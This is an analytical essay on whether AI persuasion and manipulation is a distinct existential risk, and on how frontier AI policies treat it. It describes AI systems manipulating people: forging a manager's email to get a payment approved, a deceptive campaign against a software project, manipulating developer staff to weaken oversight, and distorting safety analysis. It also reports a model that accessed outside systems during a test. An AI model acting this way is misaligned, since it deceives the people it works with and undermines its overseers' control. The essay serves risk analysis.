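The human record is a usable starting point for narrow questions. To estimate how often AI-written phishing emails will fool its staff, a company can start with the click rates for human-written ones, because the inbox, the staff and the request are the same. It can then test AI-written emails and replace the historical rate with the rate it measures.

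People with few resources of their own have taken control of states by manipulating others, so a forecaster shouldn't put the chance of an AI gaining lasting power this way at zero. The historical record also shows how they did it and where similar attempts failed. Cortés needed allies who already hated the Aztecs, Rimasauskas left a trail when he moved the money, and Madoff ran out of cash when too many clients asked for their money back. An AI would face versions of the same problems, and researchers can study each one separately, for example by measuring how often people report a suspicious approach and how quickly anyone acts on the report.

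We can't use history to combine these pieces into a single probability. In the illustrative model, an AI with a 1% chance of recruiting each person it approached found three helpers 0.8% of the time when exposure ended its campaign and 88% of the time when it could try the next person. Which result is closer to the truth depends on who can switch the AI off and whether its targets warn each other, and we can't learn either by counting past conquerors or fraudsters.

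## Is persuasion a distinct risk, or part of others?

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation by AI is a danger in its own right or mostly a symptom of other problems. When an AI agent forges a manager's email to get a clerk to approve a payment, it manipulates the clerk, but it is also misaligned, and the company's payment checks are weak. Someone trying to prevent such cases could work on any of these three problems.

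We can make the question more precise by imagining that we solve one problem at a time. Suppose AI systems could no longer manipulate anyone, no matter who told them to, but everything else stayed the same. How much of the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over our future, would disappear?

The invented numbers below show how the test works. Of 1,000 equally likely futures, 100 end in catastrophe.

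| How the catastrophe happens | Futures | Would solving manipulation prevent it? | Would solving alignment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over and didn't need to manipulate anyone | 60 | No | Yes |
| A misaligned AI takes over and needed to manipulate someone | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| People use obedient AI to manipulate others | 5 | Yes | No |
| Several things go wrong, and any one would have been enough | 10 | No | No |

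Solving manipulation would prevent 30 catastrophes. Solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend, would prevent 85. The two figures add up to more than 100 because 25 catastrophes require both a misaligned AI and a successful manipulation, so either solution would prevent them. Solving manipulation would prevent only five catastrophes that solving alignment would not. People who disagree about whether manipulation is a minor or a serious risk may agree on the facts, with the first group counting only those five catastrophes and the second counting all 30.

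### An estimate of 1 in 1,000

In a 2021 online discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah guessed that misalignment was about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who thought persuasion deserved more attention, asked whether that meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from persuasion if the risk from misalignment was 10%. Shah said that was about right. He called his inputs "very fake numbers" and said he would probably have distrusted them if they had favoured working on persuasion.

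Shah defined the risk using the same test, in which one problem is solved and the rest of the world stays unchanged. Taken literally, his definition would include a misaligned AI that had to manipulate someone to take over. But he and Dai were discussing problems that could remain even if AI systems did what their users wanted, and his reasons for a low number concern people who choose to use persuasive AI. His estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could gain power for itself by manipulating people.

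Shah thought persuasion would cause an existential catastrophe only if several things all went wrong. People would have to use AI to be very persuasive, when they might prefer to retire in luxury. AI would have to be better at persuading people than at defending them, or people would have to refuse the defence. The damage would then have to be severe enough. He also expected that a society that let this happen would coordinate so badly that some other problem would probably have ruined it anyway. Catastrophes of that kind belong in the last row of the table, so they don't count towards the risk from persuasion.

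He also argued that if he discussed other dangers at the same length, he would find 10 to 300 that seemed about as plausible. If each catastrophe could count towards only one danger, then each danger could have at most a 1 in 10 to 1 in 300 chance, depending on how many there were. But the second row of the table shows that a catastrophe can count towards two dangers at once, so this limit doesn't strictly follow. Even 1 in 300 is more than three times his estimate, so his estimate rests mostly on his other reasons.

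Dai thought misalignment was only one to five times as risky as persuasion, which would put the risk from persuasion at 2% to 10% on the same assumption. Dai mainly worried that an AI might be unable to tell a sincere moral argument from one that another AI had designed to win people over. Cautious people would then have to stop discussing moral questions, and everyone else would be easy to manipulate. Shah suggested that a person's own AI could point out that an argument was one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai replied that people fall for bad counterarguments too.

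We now know a little more about Shah's conditions. Fraudsters and political campaigns use AI to persuade people. Defences such as warnings have had mixed results. The size of the risk depends heavily on whether persuasion could do permanent damage to a whole society, and no experiment comes close to testing that.

### Persuasion before long-term planning

The most detailed case for treating persuasion as a separate risk is *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021). Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, argued that AI might become very persuasive before it could make and carry out long-term plans. Persuasion could then change society while AI systems were still too limited to seize power.

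Barnes expected this order because persuasion is easier to train. A conversation takes minutes, and a developer can immediately ask the person whether it changed their mind. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. An AI learning to carry out months-long plans would get feedback much more slowly. Persuasive AI would also have plenty of customers, since advertisers, governments and ideological groups already spend heavily on persuasion.

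Barnes described three kinds of persuasive AI. For each, she estimated the chance that about $100 million of extra effort could produce it at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

| Kind of AI | What it would do to about half the people who used it | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive stranger | Win more trust than other sources for the next few days, even though people know it may be lying | 15% |
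| Companion | Influence their opinions, after some months, about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Become their preferred adviser on questions they can't check, and filter the news they see | 30% |

She called these "very made-up numbers". So far, the order she predicted looks roughly right for short conversations. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, while the deceptive campaign against a software project in July 2026 lasted 34 hours, not months. But no experiment has shown that an AI meets any of her three definitions. Most of the effect on opinions in the debating experiments faded within months, and changing your mind about a policy is different from trusting an AI above all other sources.

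Barnes described a slower harm than a takeover. Ideologies now lose followers partly because people pass them on imperfectly, especially to children. Persuasive AI could help ideologies keep more followers, which would favour those that spread most aggressively. People who feared other groups' AI might then let their children hear only their own group's. Barnes thought the result could be stable dictatorships, or isolated groups that could no longer cooperate, and that such a world would handle other dangerous technologies badly. Solving alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the AI systems might be doing what their owners wanted.

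Barnes had serious doubts about her own case. She noted that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, as Mercier also argues, and that earlier fears about declining public reasoning had mostly been wrong. She guessed that persuasion as a separate problem was about a tenth the size of alignment failure. But she also suggested that a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble alignment failures would involve society-wide persuasion. The two guesses are compatible because the second counts cases where persuasion is part of another problem.

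If the risk from misalignment is 10%, the separate risk from persuasion is 1% by Barnes's ratio, 0.1% by Shah's, and up to 10% by Dai's. All three had thought about the problem, yet their estimates differ by a factor of up to 100, so none of the estimates deserves much confidence.

### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control of their future without any person or AI planning it. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, consider what could happen if AI systems became more persuasive than 99% of people and spread without regulation. If machines held most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might come to match whatever the machines promoted. That could be the opinions of the few people who run the systems, or whatever is profitable. For example, a company that earns more from predictable customers might end up with an AI that makes its customers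 more predictable.

AI can change beliefs without anyone intending it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot he was testing, was sentient, though Google had not designed it to convince him of that. Burtell and Woodside doubt that competition between companies would solve the problem. Customers will abandon an AI that tells obvious falsehoods, but they can't punish a company for plausible ones they never notice.

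One reason to doubt this scenario is that AI companies compete, and their systems may push people in different directions. Another is that eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot barely changed people's opinions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. That is good evidence that a company can't easily steer its users with a few sentences here and there. It is weaker evidence about a process that could take decades and affect nearly everybody, since researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison. Without such a group, it would also be hard to confirm that the process had begun.

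### One tool among several

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* covers a different danger: an AI manipulating the staff of the company that built it. It argues that researchers have paid much more attention to people misusing persuasive AI than to AI manipulating people for its own ends. According to the paper, a misaligned AI would probably try this, would probably succeed unless companies added defences, and could cause a catastrophe by weakening human oversight.

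The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The July 2026 incident shows that an AI will manipulate people as a shortcut, but not that it will do so to pursue lasting aims of its own. The evidence that it would succeed against an AI company comes mainly from tests in other settings and from the general weakness of organisations against insiders. In 2025 the paper itself judged that models were unlikely to be capable of advanced manipulation attacks.

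Persuasion deserves attention as a risk, but less than alignment does, because manipulation is only one thing a misaligned AI might do. Barnes wrote that once AI could plan better than people, we should probably focus on misaligned AI seeking power, with manipulation as "just one tool" it might use. Work on persuasion is still worthwhile because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model is aligned. Some safeguards, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment, also help against both misaligned AI and human fraudsters.

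A harder objection is that an AI unable to manipulate people might get what it wanted by hacking or honest work. In that case, solving manipulation would only change its method. Suppose that in 20 of the 25 futures where a misaligned AI used manipulation to take over, it could have taken over another way. Those futures would move to the first row of the table, and solving manipulation would prevent 10 catastrophes instead of 30.

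How often an AI could get what it needs without manipulating people depends partly on what it needs, because hacking can't win anyone's support. It also depends on security, because an AI would have more reason to target a company's employees if the company's software were much harder to break into. So manipulation could become more important as defences against other attacks improve, even if AI became no more persuasive.

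Some sceptics point instead to the weak effects of mass persuasion so far. This is evidence against scenarios that require AI to influence millions of people, including those of Barnes and of Burtell and Woodside, but it has little bearing on an AI that needs help from one engineer. Barnes thought the main limit on mass persuasion was the time that persuaders could spend with each person. A campaign can't give every voter a close friend, but a company with a popular AI companion might nearly do so. We can't infer how much influence such companions would have from the results of AI adverts and campaign texts.

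### Is persuasion too vague to measure?

Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. That would include a correct answer to a geography question. They point out that persuasion needn't involve words, and give the example of the Thai government supporting Thai restaurants abroad partly to improve people's opinion of Thailand. A ban on AI persuasion would therefore have to cover a large share of useful AI or leave many loopholes. A ban on manipulation would be narrower, but lawmakers would have to decide where manipulation begins.

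The lack of an agreed definition of manipulation is a problem for laws and company policies, but researchers can still count how many people sign a petition, donate or click on a link after talking to an AI. It is much harder to say what level of success would make a catastrophe likely. A test can show that a model raises more money than a professional, but nobody knows how to convert that result into the chance that the model could talk an engineer into disabling a safeguard.

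### What companies and regulators have decided

OpenAI originally treated persuasion as one of four main risks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from new models. The other three were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The announcement doesn't explain which criterion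 persuasion failed. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI may have left out persuasion because its criteria require harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual change in public opinion is not instantaneous, and people can change their minds again. But if an AI tricked an employee into releasing a copy of a dangerous model, the damage could be immediate and impossible to undo. The criteria therefore give a better reason for leaving out mass persuasion than for leaving out manipulation of a few important people.

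The European Union took the opposite approach in its July 2025 code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models who follow the code must always assess four risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

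The code lets companies set their own risk thresholds. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and what precautions it would take as the risk grew. The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, as they are for manipulation. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the code's mention of democratic processes in connection with harmful manipulation but found the wording too abstract, and wanted it to name specific threats, such as fake messages and calls that discourage people from voting.

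Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new category built on the company's research into how AI manipulates people. Under the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The experiments with debaters and fundraisers wouldn't be enough to show that a model had reached this threshold, because they measured shifts in opinion and small donations.

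Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory because research on the subject is still new. For a model that reached it, the company recommends the same protection against theft as for its CBRN and cyberattack thresholds. It argues against more expensive security because manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is reasonable for propaganda but fits less well when the target is a single official with an urgent decision to make.

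In 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. The framework covers the same four risks as the code, but OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of all of them except manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no risk levels for it, and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

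OpenAI's examples of severe harm in that document are a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. Manipulation could do a lot of damage without meeting that standard. The average loss in the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 was only about $40,000, so even a large wave of fraud could consist entirely of small incidents.

OpenAI's policy may change again. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

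Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but none specifically for persuasion. It treats manipulation as something a misaligned AI might do, and Anthropic recommends that developers look for evidence that their models lack any tendency to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it deals with other harms and additional legal duties elsewhere.

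| Policy | Place of manipulation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Outside the framework | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | One of four risks | None yet |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | A form of misuse | One, exploratory |
| Anthropic (2026) | Possible behaviour of misaligned AI | None of its own |
| EU code (2025) | One of four risks that companies must always assess | Each company sets its own |

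Where the companies have a category for manipulation, it mainly covers people who misuse AI. They classify AI that manipulates people for its own purposes as misalignment or loss of control. For example, OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes an AI that independently does something that would count as extortion if a person did it. Google DeepMind has a separate warning level for models that might be stealthy enough to seriously undermine human control.

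This division makes sense because the remedies differ. A company can close a fraudster's account, but it has to retrain or restrict a misaligned model. But the people assessing loss of control need the results of persuasion tests, which may end up in another category. Monitoring a model after release also can't protect the staff who work with it beforehand. OpenAI's governance framework partly covers this gap by applying to some internal uses in which a model might get around oversight.

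Anthropic's policy identifies a form of manipulation that persuasion tests would probably miss. As AI systems take over more of the company's research, they may also produce much of the analysis that its staff use to judge whether the systems are safe. A misaligned AI could then mislead the company by distorting that analysis, without having to win an argument.
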